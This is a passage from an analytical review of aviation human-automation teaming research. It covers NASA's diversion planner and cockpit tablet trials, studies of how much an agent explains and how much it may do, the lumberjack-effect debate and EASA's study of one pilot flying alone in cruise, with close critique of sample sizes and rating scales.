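The sliders were meant to let the operator negotiate with the planner. Operators rated them highly, with 8.33 for usefulness in choosing an airport, but their use varied by event. Five of the six operators changed the weight on distance during the lavatory fire. Two adjusted weights when the destination had bad weather, one did so during the wheel-well fire, and one during the medical emergency. Strybel and colleagues list no adjustments for the remaining events, which included failed anti-skid brakes and an overheated windshield.

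Operators who left a slider alone may have done so because the preset weights suited the event, not out of neglect. In the lavatory fire, five out of six people corrected the same weight, so the play probably has the wrong preset. Whoever maintains the plays should change it so that the next operator does not have to spend time correcting it during a fire. The sliders were useful there for finding a fault in the play. The experiment gives only a few examples of a different benefit, negotiation over an unusual case.

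### Did the features reduce workload?

During the scenarios, the operators rated their workload from 1 to 5 at regular intervals. They gave lower ratings with the features on, and the ratings fell as the session went on. Brandt's end-of-day ratings, which were collected separately, agree with these, so it is reasonable to believe that the operators felt less burdened with the features on.

In their 2018 summary, Battiste and colleagues write that workload was lower "as measured by both subjective rating and eye-gaze duration data". The published gaze data do not support this, so the case for lower workload rests on the ratings. Looking time nearly doubled on the planner and also rose on the map, which suggests higher workload, if long looking indicates workload at all. Only looking time on the other displays fell. That could mean less searching, but the drop was 6 seconds, against an increase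 of 43 seconds on the planner and map, and Strybel and colleagues had treated the same measure as a sign of verification, using gaze to find out whether people used the tools.

Shively was more cautious in 2017, telling the NATO working group that the data suggested "potential advantages and disadvantages" of teaming.

### The same tools in the cockpit

A captain has to agree to any diversion, so NASA and its university partners next put the planner, alerts and plays on a tablet beside the captain's seat. Twelve airline pilots tried it in a Boeing 737 motion simulator in Iowa, while researchers in California played the dispatcher and the air traffic controllers. All were working Boeing pilots, but only one was current on the 737.

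Each pilot flew six scenarios of about 15 minutes, three with the features and three without. Each set of three included a mild, a moderate and a severe event, and each event began about four minutes into the flight. With the features off, the tablet showed the ranked airports without the reasons for the ranking, and the pilot had to find the right checklist in a paper handbook. With the features on, the tablet showed the table, the sliders and an electronic checklist in which the automation performed some of the steps.

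Pilots took almost the same time to resolve the events with the features on or off. The features had no significant effect on the workload and awareness ratings pilots gave after each flight, or on their trust ratings. Workload scores averaged about 46 out of 100 for severe events and between 32 and 33 for milder ones, so the scale could register a difference. A benefit as large as the gap between a severe event and a moderate one would probably have shown up, but a smaller one could have been missed.

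When the pilots compared the versions directly, they significantly favoured the features on four of five questions, including workload. The exception was situation awareness. One pilot estimated that the features reduced workload by 75%, which differs greatly from the ratings given after the flights.

This gap between preference and performance has several possible causes. A rating given straight after a flight may mostly reflect how bad the emergency was, whereas a direct comparison prompts the pilot to think about the tools. Pilots may also remember the irritation of searching a handbook and forget the time they spent reading the table. Or they may have judged how much the tools would help after more practice, which is useful for designers to know. The preference still matters because pilots will avoid a tool they dislike and so get no benefit from it, but liking a tool doesn't show that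 it improves performance.

Many of the pilots hardly used the sliders. Five never moved a weight, and two others moved weights in only one scenario. The researchers thought this uneven use, after minimal training, might explain why the features had no average effect. If so, the experiment measured the effect of offering the features, as an airline would see when it first installed them, rather than the effect of using them well.

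Most pilots took the planner's top-ranked airport when the event was mild, but fewer did when it was severe. In the severe events, four pilots took it with the features on and six with them off. Four pilots with the features on and three with them off rejected every airport on the list. These differences of one or two pilots between the versions are too small to mean anything. The pilots were least inclined to take the planner's advice in severe events, when a lone pilot most needs a second opinion. The researchers suggested that transparency may matter less when a decision has to be quick, as with a wheel-well fire.

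The pilots also found the explanation incomplete. The tablet's map did not show storms, so pilots sometimes wondered why the planner proposed a route that bent around what looked like clear air. The table explained the choice of airport but not the route, and a pilot who doubts the route may reasonably doubt the airport as well.

### Which feature made the difference?

Both experiments switched the features on and off together, so the researchers cannot tell whether the table, the sliders or the electronic checklist produced a given result, or whether one feature helped while another hindered.

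The electronic checklist is the most obvious possible explanation for these results. In the cockpit, pilots with the features on spent about 10% of the event looking for and reading documents, compared with 18% when they had to use the handbook. The share of the event they spent on the tablet rose from 34% to 47%. Much of that shift would occur with any electronic checklist, even one attached to a planner that explained nothing. Ground operators liked their electronic checklist better than any other feature, and one said it was "right there on the screen". The checklist did mark which tasks belonged to the automation, which is a teaming idea, but it is unclear how much of its appeal came from that and how much from not having to handle paper.

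The pilots were no faster overall, which is a little surprising because the automation did part of the checklist for them. They may have spent the time they saved reading the table. If those two effects cancelled out, the average would not show that one feature saved time and the other added it. The results are equally consistent with neither feature having any effect.

Switching three features on and off independently would require eight versions of the station, too many for a small group of participants. A simpler design would give everyone the electronic checklist and vary only the table and sliders. A difference in results would then provide evidence about transparency and two-way communication, the principles the experiments were supposed to evaluate.

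### Why time on the tablet proves little

The cockpit researchers checked whether pilots who used the tools more benefited from them. With the features on, pilots who spent a larger share of the event looking at the tablet reported lower workload and higher awareness. With the features off, time on the tablet was unrelated to either. This pattern does not by itself show that using the features helped the pilots.

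A light workload could easily have led pilots to look at the tablet more, rather than the other way round. A pilot who recognises a fault at once and has the aircraft under control has time to read the tablet and afterwards reports a light workload, while one who struggles to fly watches the instruments and reports a heavy one. This would produce the correlation even if the tablet helped neither pilot. The lack of a correlation with the features off does not rule this out, because the plain tablet had little to read and even pilots with time to spare had no reason to keep looking at it.

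Pilots spent relatively more time on the tablet in moderate events than in severe ones, and moderate events had lower workload. If the analysis pooled the flights, differences in event severity may also explain some of the correlation.

The two correlations are also less separate than they look. The pilots rated their awareness with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a ten-item questionnaire that combines its answers as

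awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

A pilot who feels less pressed rates demand lower, and so gets a higher awareness score without knowing anything more about the flight. Workload and awareness ratings were strongly related in this experiment. Once the researchers controlled for this overlap, the link between tablet time and workload shrank to −0.28, which was only marginally significant, and the link between tablet time and awareness shrank to 0.21, which was not significant.

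To show causation, an experimenter has to control how much people use the tool. The experimenter could, for example, train a random half of the pilots until they use the table and sliders fluently, then compare them with the rest in the same emergencies.

### Ratings of awareness can miss a missed event

Neither experiment tested what participants knew by questioning them. The evidence on whether the features improved awareness consists of the ground operators' rating of 8.67, which suggests they did, and a set of SART scores, which suggests they did not.

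In a later NASA experiment, such scores showed no benefit from a software assistant. For *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) had ten certified drone pilots each manage four small drones mapping a simulated wildfire. In half of the trials, the assistant tracked the risk to the mission, gave its reasons when asked and recommended plays. The average SART score was 27.25 with the assistant and 27.40 without it, out of a possible 46. Workload and trust did not differ significantly either.

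The pilots' actions differed a great deal. In one type of scenario, a drone's battery began to drain abnormally fast. Without the assistant, only two of the ten pilots called a play in response, and most of the others failed to notice the problem. With it, all ten acted. When worsening visibility affected all four drones, five pilots acted without the assistant and ten with it. The battery result is hard to put down to chance. Eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant and none only when they lacked it, and if the assistant made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur with probability

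2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.008

Pilots who miss an event have no reason to rate their awareness lower, and Dulchinos and colleagues doubted that SART, a self-rating scale, was sensitive enough. The same doubt applies to the flat awareness scores from the cockpit tablet and the very favorable rating from the ground station.

The drone result is good evidence that a well-timed alert helps, but weaker evidence for teaming in the fuller sense, because all but one of the pilots followed the assistant's recommended play in both kinds of event, and only half previewed a play before executing it. Since the researchers had scripted recommendations that fitted the event, a pilot could act correctly by following the advice without understanding the situation any better than a pilot who missed it.

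### No wrong answers to catch

Battiste and colleagues claim in their abstract that the features create more trust in the automation "when appropriate, and less when not". Testing this requires cases in which trust is inappropriate, but none of the published accounts of the ground-station or cockpit experiments describes a planted error. Trust ratings in the cockpit also did not differ between the versions.

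The planner may have made mistakes during the sessions. Two of the six ground operators did not agree that its recommendations were generally what they would have chosen, but disagreement shows an error only if the right answer is known. The pilots who rejected every airport in a severe event may have seen something the planner overlooked, or they may have rejected good advice, as the crews that chose Colorado Springs in 2010 did. In the 2010 experiment, the simulated landing showed who was right, and in NASA's earlier test with separated crews, expert pilots judged the choice of airport. The experiments on teaming features had no published equivalent of either check.

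Without such a check, the main findings from the ground station fit two opposite explanations. Operators may take longer because they examine the recommendation properly, and become more confident because their decisions are better. Or they may spend the extra time reading a persuasive table, look less at independent sources, and become surer of whatever the planner put first. Planted errors would quickly distinguish the two. If the features improve scrutiny, operators should catch more of the errors with them on, but if they mainly make the recommendation more persuasive, operators should catch fewer and feel more confident about the ones they miss.

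### What six or twelve people can reveal

Brandt and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and say they mainly wanted to demonstrate the features and gather feedback. Six people are enough for that, since an interface needs work if it irritates four of six users. The participants did find real faults, notably in the voice functions.

Six people are too few for most comparisons of performance. When each participant tries both versions, an experiment with six people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change is at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. With twelve participants, the threshold is about 0.9 times.

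The route-change times show what this means in practice. The reported p-value implies that the individual slowdowns had a standard deviation of about 29 seconds, so the smallest effect that six operators would reliably reveal is

1.44 × 29 ≈ 42 seconds

The observed slowdown of 37 seconds was a little below that, so the researchers were somewhat lucky to detect it. Had the true slowdown been 30 seconds, they would have missed it about half the time. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 68 seconds. The features probably slowed these operators down, but the slowdown could be trivial or more than a minute.

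The same arithmetic applies to the cockpit. If the pilots' changes in workload had a standard deviation of 15 points, a figure chosen for illustration, an experiment with twelve pilots would reliably detect only changes of about 13 points or more, which is nearly the difference between a severe emergency and a moderate one. A five-point reduction could be worthwhile on a long flight but would usually go undetected. "No significant effect" in this experiment therefore means that the features did not greatly change the pilots' workload, though they may have modestly helped or harmed it.

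Bad decisions are even harder to measure because they are rare. Six operators handling six diversions each make 36 decisions with each version. Even if all 36 were good, the true rate of bad ones could be as high as 8%. If operators chose a poor airport in 10% of diversions and the features halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 diversions with each version, or 72 operators working sessions like these, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Strybel and colleagues called for evaluations with enough statistical power, operators of varying skill and long-term use. The first experiments fell far short of the statistical power needed to detect such a change.

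Planting errors in the planner's recommendations would reduce the sample size needed. If the features raised the share of operators who catch a bad recommendation from 40% to 70%, about 40 planted errors per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. But each operator could face only one or two before becoming suspicious of everything the planner offered, so the experiment would still need several times as many people as NASA had.

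## Experiments on how much an agent explains and how much it may do

NASA's ground-station comparison tested explanations together with other tools, and its planner could only make recommendations. Other researchers have varied how much an agent explains, how much it may do, or both, though mostly in tasks less like airline dispatch.

### One recommendation, three amounts of explanation

The experiment closest to flight following used the same diversion planner. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), Sadler, Battiste and colleagues reported on 12 airline pilots who each worked six scenarios at NASA's ground station. In each scenario, the pilot had to choose a diversion airport for each of six aircraft over Colorado and the neighbouring states, under time pressure.

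The planner always recommended a runway and gave its length, the type of approach and the distance. In a third of the scenarios it gave nothing more. In another third it added a success figure, such as a 55% chance of completing the approach and landing on the first attempt. In the rest it also gave its reasons, in short statements about the route, the approach and the landing. In all three versions, the pilots could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts behind the recommendation.

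The best airport the planner could find had a success figure of at least 80% for half of the aircraft and 40% to 65% for the other half.

| What the pilots did | No success figure | Success figure, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather or chart, low-risk flights | about 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the weather or chart, high-risk flights | 65% | 41–44% |
| Explored other airports, low-risk flights | 74% | 37–38% |
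| Explored other airports, high-risk flights | 73% | 76–78% |

Without the figure, the pilots explored alternatives equally often for safe and dangerous flights. When they had it, they did not explore alternatives for many of the safe flights but still did so for the dangerous ones, which is a sensible use of time when six aircraft are waiting.

The drop in checking is less welcome. Exploring other airports can turn up a better option, but a pilot has to check the weather or the chart to find out that the planner's information is out of date. Pilots who saw the success figure checked them less often, even for flights that the planner rated as risky.

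Adding reasons to the percentage made no significant difference to either behaviour, so the percentage alone seems to account for most of the effect. The reasons may have mattered more for trust, which was lowest when pilots saw only the recommendation and highest when they saw the full explanation. The reasons did not necessarily teach the pilots how the planner worked. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested that the planner use a decision method that was effectively the one it already used.

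The pilots' trust rose with the amount of explanation, although the quality of the advice stayed the same. The recommended airport was always the best one by the planner's own calculation, so the experiment did not test whether pilots would trust incorrect advice less.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 recommendations rest on an outdated weather report, and that a pilot who checks the weather always notices. Pilots who check 63% of the recommendations, roughly the rate without the figure, would miss about 7 of the 20, while those who check 37%, roughly the rate with it, would miss about 13. The time saved might still be worth the extra errors, but an airline would want to know both before deciding.

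The pilots' final choices add little evidence. They took the recommended runway between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the condition. The paper's abstract reports that agreement rose with the explanation, but the statistical test found no significant effect. On high-risk flights, fewer pilots accepted every recommendation when they had the reasons (two of 12) than when they had no explanation (five of 12), perhaps because the reasons gave them grounds for doubt. But pilots who rejected the planner's choice picked an airport that the planner rated lower, and nobody independently judged which was better.

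The experiment represents the planner and the kind of decision involved in flight following well, but the rest of the job less well. None of the participants was working as a dispatcher, and they diverted aircraft without consulting a captain or air traffic control, either of whom might have caught a bad choice.

### Showing more, and asking first

Sadler and colleagues describe a model by Chen and co-workers that distinguishes what an agent is doing, why, and what will happen next. When time is short, the operator may need only the first and last of these, and reading the reasons may do harm by delaying the decision.

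Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, separately varied how much an agent explained and how much it was allowed to do. Twenty-four US Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a single screen. They turned off warning lights, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target and kept two fuel tanks near a set level.

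Software estimated the aviators' workload from a model of the tasks. It relieved them of a job when the estimate rose too high and returned the job when the estimate fell too low. In half of the sessions, a side panel showed the estimate and the thresholds and let the aviators adjust the software's decisions to some extent. In the other half, they saw only a row of switches. Independently of which display they had, the software either suggested each change and left the decision to the aviator, or made the change itself.

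Each aviator worked all four combinations for ten minutes. The screen froze at intervals, and the aviator answered questions about the situation. In the table, scores for comprehension and projection (anticipating what comes next) run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Self-rated workload runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Panel hidden, software decides | Panel hidden, aviator decides | Panel shown, software decides | Panel shown, aviator decides |
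|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The aviators understood the situation better when they made the decision themselves, with or without the panel. This was the largest effect on awareness in the experiment. Part of it may come from a question about which tasks the software had performed during the previous round, since people tend to remember their own decisions better than changes that happened while they were busy elsewhere. Still, a dispatcher would benefit from remembering which flights the software has already rerouted.

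When the software decided, the aviators could neither refuse a change nor reverse it, so the experiment compared consent with a complete loss of control over the division of work. Shively later described a "veto" mode for NASA's agent, in which the software goes ahead unless the operator objects. That mode gives the operator an intermediate level of control, and these results don't show whether its effects would be closer to those of consent or those of having no control.

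The findings on the panel are confusing. Vogl and colleagues conclude that it raised workload and impaired multitasking, and they recommend showing it only on demand. Their combined measure of workload differed significantly between the displays, but the aviators rated their workload almost the same with and without the panel, and the published averages for multitasking efficiency are better with it. In the summary, they also report that projection was better with the panel hidden, but the averages are much better with it shown.

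The case for asking the aviator first is much stronger than the case for hiding the panel, unless the table of averages contains an error. There is also reason for some caution about the high projection scores, because one question was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with flying.

Trust depended mainly on who made the decision. The Army's panel had no significant effect on it, whereas the explanations in Sadler's experiment raised it. But the two displays explained different things. NASA's planner explained the prospects of a landing that the pilot had to choose. The Army's panel explained an estimate of how busy the aviator was, and an operator can have little use for that while still wanting the kind of explanation NASA's planner gave.

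Designers set the Army's automation to score about 80% on most of the jobs, a little better than a novice, so it did make mistakes. A wrongly tuned radio produced static. Because the automation was equally reliable in every session, the experiment could not show whether trust changes with performance.

Industrial research is more favourable to automation that adapts to its user. In *Teaming with Technology*, Jessica Johnson combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that it reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These results are encouraging, but factory cells differ too much from cockpits for them to count as evidence for aviation. The Army's task also differs from a dispatcher's. Its participants were professionals, but they had only four simple jobs and ten minutes, with no captain to talk to and no flight to follow for hours.

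### An automated pilot that keeps its distance

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had an automated pilot fly the aircraft, whereas the software in the Army experiment took over small jobs. For this 2024 study at Georgia Tech, 28 people with an average age of 23 sat in a simulator cabin and played intelligence analysts, picking out armed ships among fishing and cargo vessels along a coast. The aircraft took damage when it was inside a zone around any armed ship.

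In the simpler version, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to give it a new waypoint whenever the pattern led into a zone. In the more autonomous version, it planned its own route around the zones. The analyst could redirect the automated pilot in both versions.

The avoidance relied on a control barrier function, a mathematical limit on how quickly the aircraft may approach danger. Let h be the aircraft's distance from the edge of a zone, positive on the outside. The software permits only commands that satisfy

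rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant in the simplest case. With an invented value of 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres from the edge may close in at up to 100 metres per second. At 200 metres the limit is 20, and at the edge it is zero, so the aircraft can fly along the boundary but not across it. Among the permitted commands, the software picks the one nearest to what the automated pilot was going to do anyway. Far from any ship, the limit therefore changes nothing.

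With few ships, damage was negligible in both versions. With more and faster ships, damage rose when the analyst had to avoid them and mostly stayed low when the automated pilot did. But the missions then took longer, and participants complained of wide turns and sluggish manoeuvres. Agbeyibor and colleagues combined damage and time, equally weighted, into a score from 0 to 1. In the busy scenario, scores varied much less between participants in the more autonomous version, where the middle half spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 in the simpler one.

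When several ships closed in and their zones overlapped, sometimes no command satisfied every limit. The software gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into a zone and took damage unless the participant steered it away. Five outlying damage scores came from such failures, and the published chart leaves out another five that were even more extreme.

The analysts had the authority to prevent this, but they had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong, so noticing the problem took up the time they had to override the agent. An alarm would have been a small addition, because the software can detect when its calculation has no solution. When an agent acts by itself, a warning that it has stopped protecting the aircraft is probably more useful than any number of explanations for its ordinary turns.

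The figures are weak evidence that automated avoidance reduced participants' awareness. In the busy scenario, 19 of 27 participants (70.3%) passed a question about the situation when they had to do the avoiding, and 12 of 27 (44.4%) passed when the automated pilot did it. But the questions apparently differed. The paper's example for the first case was how many red targets appeared, and its example for the second was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may have been harder. With few ships to watch, awareness did not differ between the versions.

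Eye trackers recorded no significant difference in where the participants looked. If their awareness did fall, they were still watching the right screen, so gaze alone would not be enough to judge whether an operator is informed.

Participants who had experienced a failure said they trusted the automated pilot less afterwards. Agbeyibor and colleagues describe this as calibration. The drop could equally be overreaction, but the interviews offer some support for calibration. Most participants were willing to leave general navigation to the automated pilot but were reluctant to rely on it close to armed ships, where it did fail.

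This task is closer to the job of a lone pilot whose aircraft flies itself than to dispatching. The participants looked after one aircraft from inside it, and they were not professional crew. An airline captain would probably question a strange turn sooner. A ground operator following 20 flights, each with an agent like this on board, would be less likely to notice it.

### Better routine, worse recovery

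The Georgia Tech results fit an older idea called the lumberjack effect. The more of a task automation does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare automation to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. They had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

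Kendall's tau measured how closely the ranking of versions in each experiment, from least to most automated, matched the ranking of their results. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Across the experiments, tau averaged 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to resume the work by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload tended to fall as automation rose, but not consistently across experiments.

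The decline was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure is less certain because only two of the six appear to have measured recovery. Still, the proposed explanation is plausible: people who have to choose an action keep track of the situation in order to choose, and they can stop doing so when the automation chooses for them.

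A 2019 experiment on commanding several unmanned vehicles shows why giving automation more of the work is attractive. Twenty-four people defended a simulated base with a partner, either another person or software. Teams did better on every measure, and with less workload, when each partner worked within its own role than when the operator directed everything. This counts somewhat against NASA's principle that the operator should hand out the tasks. But the reported benefits were in performance and workload, where the trade-off would lead us to expect benefits as long as nothing fails.

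Most of the evidence behind the 2014 analysis came from students in laboratories. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. In each condition, software gave the operators a different amount of help with running procedures on the pressure relief system. More automation did not impair their handling of a fault, and their measured awareness improved. They concluded that the lumberjack idea "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

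Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve failed to close while the software assisting the operators kept working. They also point out that the awareness test asked which readings were important, which an experienced operator may know without knowing their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real difference. It had no measure of routine performance to compare with recovery, and the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and stood by their scepticism.

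The objection about the valve is the most useful for flight following because it separates two kinds of failure. A planner that does more of the work may well help the operator deal with a fault in the aircraft, such as an engine fire, but it may leave the operator less able to cope with a fault in the planner itself, such as a wrong entry in its hospital database. Both sides could therefore be right about the case they studied. NASA and the FAA tested aircraft faults by failing hydraulic systems and generators in the simulator, while the silent failures at Georgia Tech were faults in the assistant.

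Wickens and colleagues concede that their analysis did not include real operators in complex settings, and they regard the matter as open. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had gone further, doubting that anyone can predict performance in a complex system from such general findings, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, a reassuring result from a nuclear control room would apply no better to a dispatch office than a worrying one from a student laboratory, and an airline would have to test its own system with its own staff.

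In the meantime, designers have reason to be careful about moving from systems that analyse options to systems that choose among them. NASA's diversion planner already does much of the choosing by ranking the options, although the operator keeps the authority to decide. Dulchinos and colleagues report that NASA's later assistant for wildfire drones went further. When its risk score for the mission reached 50 out of 100, it selected a play for the affected drones in advance, and the pilot could carry it out, change it or look for another. The assistant matched its recommendations to the type of risk, so the experiment could not show how pilots would recover from a bad recommendation.

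A ground operator could stay in practice at choosing diversion airports by naming a provisional one before opening the planner's list. If the planner recommended a different one, the operator would have a reason to check the weather. This step would add time to every diversion, and an operator with ten flights waiting would be the most likely to skip it.

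## The European safety study of one pilot alone in cruise

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings from one setting can predict how people will perform in another. If they are right, a regulator has to study the particular operation that a manufacturer or airline wants to introduce. EASA was in this position when aircraft manufacturers approached it about eMCO, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. It hired NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, to find out whether eMCO could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. NLR worked with its German counterpart, DLR, and three smaller partners. EASA's leaflet *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework* gives a budget of €930,000 and a start date of August 2022. The final reports are dated June 2025.

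### Comparing one pilot with two, event by event

Long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers argue that modern automation would let a crew of two do the same. European guidance already allows a tired pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. In eMCO, one pilot would fly alone for two to two and a half hours.

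Rutten and colleagues started from Roelen's 2023 description of normal two-pilot flying. They then asked what would change with one pilot at the controls in 25 scenarios, from a planned handover to a hijacking. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

When fuel may be leaking, the pilot has to confirm the leak, find it, carry out the procedure and usually land as soon as possible. A lone pilot has no colleague to cross-check these steps, so Rutten and colleagues require an aircraft system or a procedure to do it before they would accept that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. They set much the same requirement in ten of the 25 scenarios. NASA's 2016 diagram of a fuel leak also lacked this cross-check.

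This method is good at finding functions that disappear with the second pilot, but it doesn't estimate how often their absence would cause an accident. The minutes of a February 2024 stakeholder meeting, published in *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop* (Ferraiuolo, 2024), record that the project's studies would "only produce anecdotal evidence" and that extended simulator studies would have to follow.

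### A sick passenger off the coast of Portugal

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews each flew two difficult flights in an Airbus A350 training simulator in Munich. On both flights the captain left the cockpit to rest, and a colleague, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. The captains waited in a briefing room or the coffee bar rather than sleeping. To imitate the effects of waking up, they had to sit for 15 minutes after returning without acting or joining in decisions.

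The first flight was passing Lisbon on its way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. Ten minutes into the rest period, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger. At 20 minutes he was unconscious. At 30 minutes he had regained consciousness and a doctor on board called his condition stable, but about five minutes later the doctor said it was critical and recommended landing as quickly as possible. Meanwhile, strong winds closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport.

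The lone pilot first had to decide when to call the captain, which the procedures did not make clear. Two pilots called after the first report and two after the second. The other five waited until the last report, when they could no longer avoid a diversion. The early callers expected their workload to rise and wanted time to analyse the problem with the captain. The late callers gave more priority to reaching the destination.

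Rutten and colleagues report that the early callers had a lower workload, but the published ratings support this only weakly. Until the captain could take part, mental demand averaged 3.9 out of 10 for both early and late callers. One early caller, whose crew picked a very close airport and had to descend steeply, rated it 8.5. Without him, the early callers' average is 2.3. A rule to call early is still sensible, because it gives the second pilot time to catch up before the crew has to decide.

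The reluctance to call may be stronger on a real flight. In the simulator, an early call had no downside for the captain, but in service it would take away sleep that the crew may need later. Niedermeier and Buch point out that if an airline had planned the flight up to an extended duty limit, ending the rest could itself force a diversion. Rutten and colleagues expect no savings from eMCO unless regulators extend those limits, so the extension needed for savings would also give a lone pilot a stronger reason not to ask for help.

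Three of the late callers chose an airport before the captain was back. Two chose Seville, and their captains agreed. The third turned towards Lisbon because he had overlooked its closure. His captain was back in the seat about three minutes after the call, but they didn't begin their briefing for another five. They then worked through FORDEC, a method for reviewing the facts, options, and risks and benefits before deciding. The first officer noticed the mistake, and they went to Faro instead. The mistake added only a few minutes of flight time, but it would have mattered more if they had discovered it on the approach.

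For Rutten and colleagues, this case shows how vulnerable a single pilot's decisions are. That is fair, but a second pilot in the cockpit was not enough to prevent the same mistake. In another crew, the captain had returned to the cockpit and initially chose Lisbon without noticing the closure. Niedermeier and Buch also mention in one passage that the captain of the Faro flight asked for radar vectors to Lisbon. The joint review seems to have mattered more than the presence of a second person. Software could also make this check, because it can look up whether an airport is closed. The lone pilots received the closure notice on paper.

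The crews could also contact the airline and a medical hotline, both played by researchers from scripts. The hotline first advised continuing, then later advised diverting but could not help choose an airport. Help from the ground is useful only if someone in the cockpit has time to read it. The crew that descended steeply asked the hotline about medical care at its chosen airport but never looked for the answer.

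### When the rules were clear, and when the pilots broke them

On the second flight, from Munich towards San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated about ten minutes after the captain had left. The checklist for this fault required the pilot flying to call the captain, and all nine pilots did so within four minutes. As the captain came back, the other hydraulic system lost fluid, which left the aircraft relying on an electrical backup.

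| Result in the A350 simulator | Sick passenger | Hydraulic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the captain, minutes into the rest period | 12–38 | 10–14 |
| Pilot flying's mental demand until the captain could act (median, 0–10) | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Pilot flying's mental demand afterwards (median, 0–10) | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Captains who acted before the 15 minutes were up | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Crews recorded as completing the handover briefing | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

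A definite criterion removed the hesitation seen with the sick passenger, but most captains then entered data or joined in decisions before the procedure allowed it. Several pilots called a fixed waiting time unrealistic, especially for the person in command. These captains were wide awake, so breaking the rule did no harm. A captain who had been asleep might feel the same urge to step in but be less able to do it well.

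Only three crews recorded a handover briefing after the hydraulic failures, when the captain had more to catch up on. A busy pilot does not have time for the briefing, so crews are likely to skip it when they need it most. Rutten and colleagues want the aircraft to show the returning pilot a summary of what has changed. The pilot could study it while waking up, without interrupting the colleague who is flying.

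The captains' own ratings do not show how well they caught up. On the flight with the sick passenger, the median SART score for the period before the captains could act was 49.6 out of 70 for the captains and 39.0 for the pilots who had been flying throughout. The captains had just come from the coffee bar, so they are unlikely to have known more about the flight. Their scores were probably higher because they had experienced less of the pressure that lowers a SART score.

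### Real sleep, then an engine fire

In a second experiment, the resting pilots did sleep. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes five crews who came to DLR's A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning, after less than four hours' sleep on average. The captain flew while the first officer slept in the reclined cockpit seat, with electrodes on his face to record his sleep stages.

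Two crews completed a rest period of two and a half hours. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that their destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The two crews with the full rest period faced the same fire 40 minutes after their rest ended.

| Average time from the fire warning, in minutes | Full rest period (2 crews) | Rest cut short (3 crews) |
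|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The crews with a newly woken first officer were practically as fast at the urgent steps. They took longer to clear the warning, which is not urgent, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes. Their speed at the urgent steps is one of the results most favourable to eMCO. Others were that the captains rated their workload during the rest period as comfortable or lower, and that planned handovers revealed no particular problems. The first officers who had the full rest period slept for an average of 99 of the 130 minutes available.

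However, the engine-fire result covers a mild case. The first officers had already woken for the airport closure about four minutes before the fire, so no captain faced it with a colleague still asleep. Recordings were available for two of the three, and both had woken from light sleep. Fischer and colleagues also note that grogginess generally affects speed less than accuracy, and speed was their main measure. All the crews had flown an eMCO rest period, so the experiment did not compare eMCO with normal two-pilot flying.

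One of the three newly woken first officers judged himself unfit to act. His captain did both jobs successfully but said it took more effort. One case in three crews is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%, so this experiment cannot show whether it would happen rarely or on most flights.

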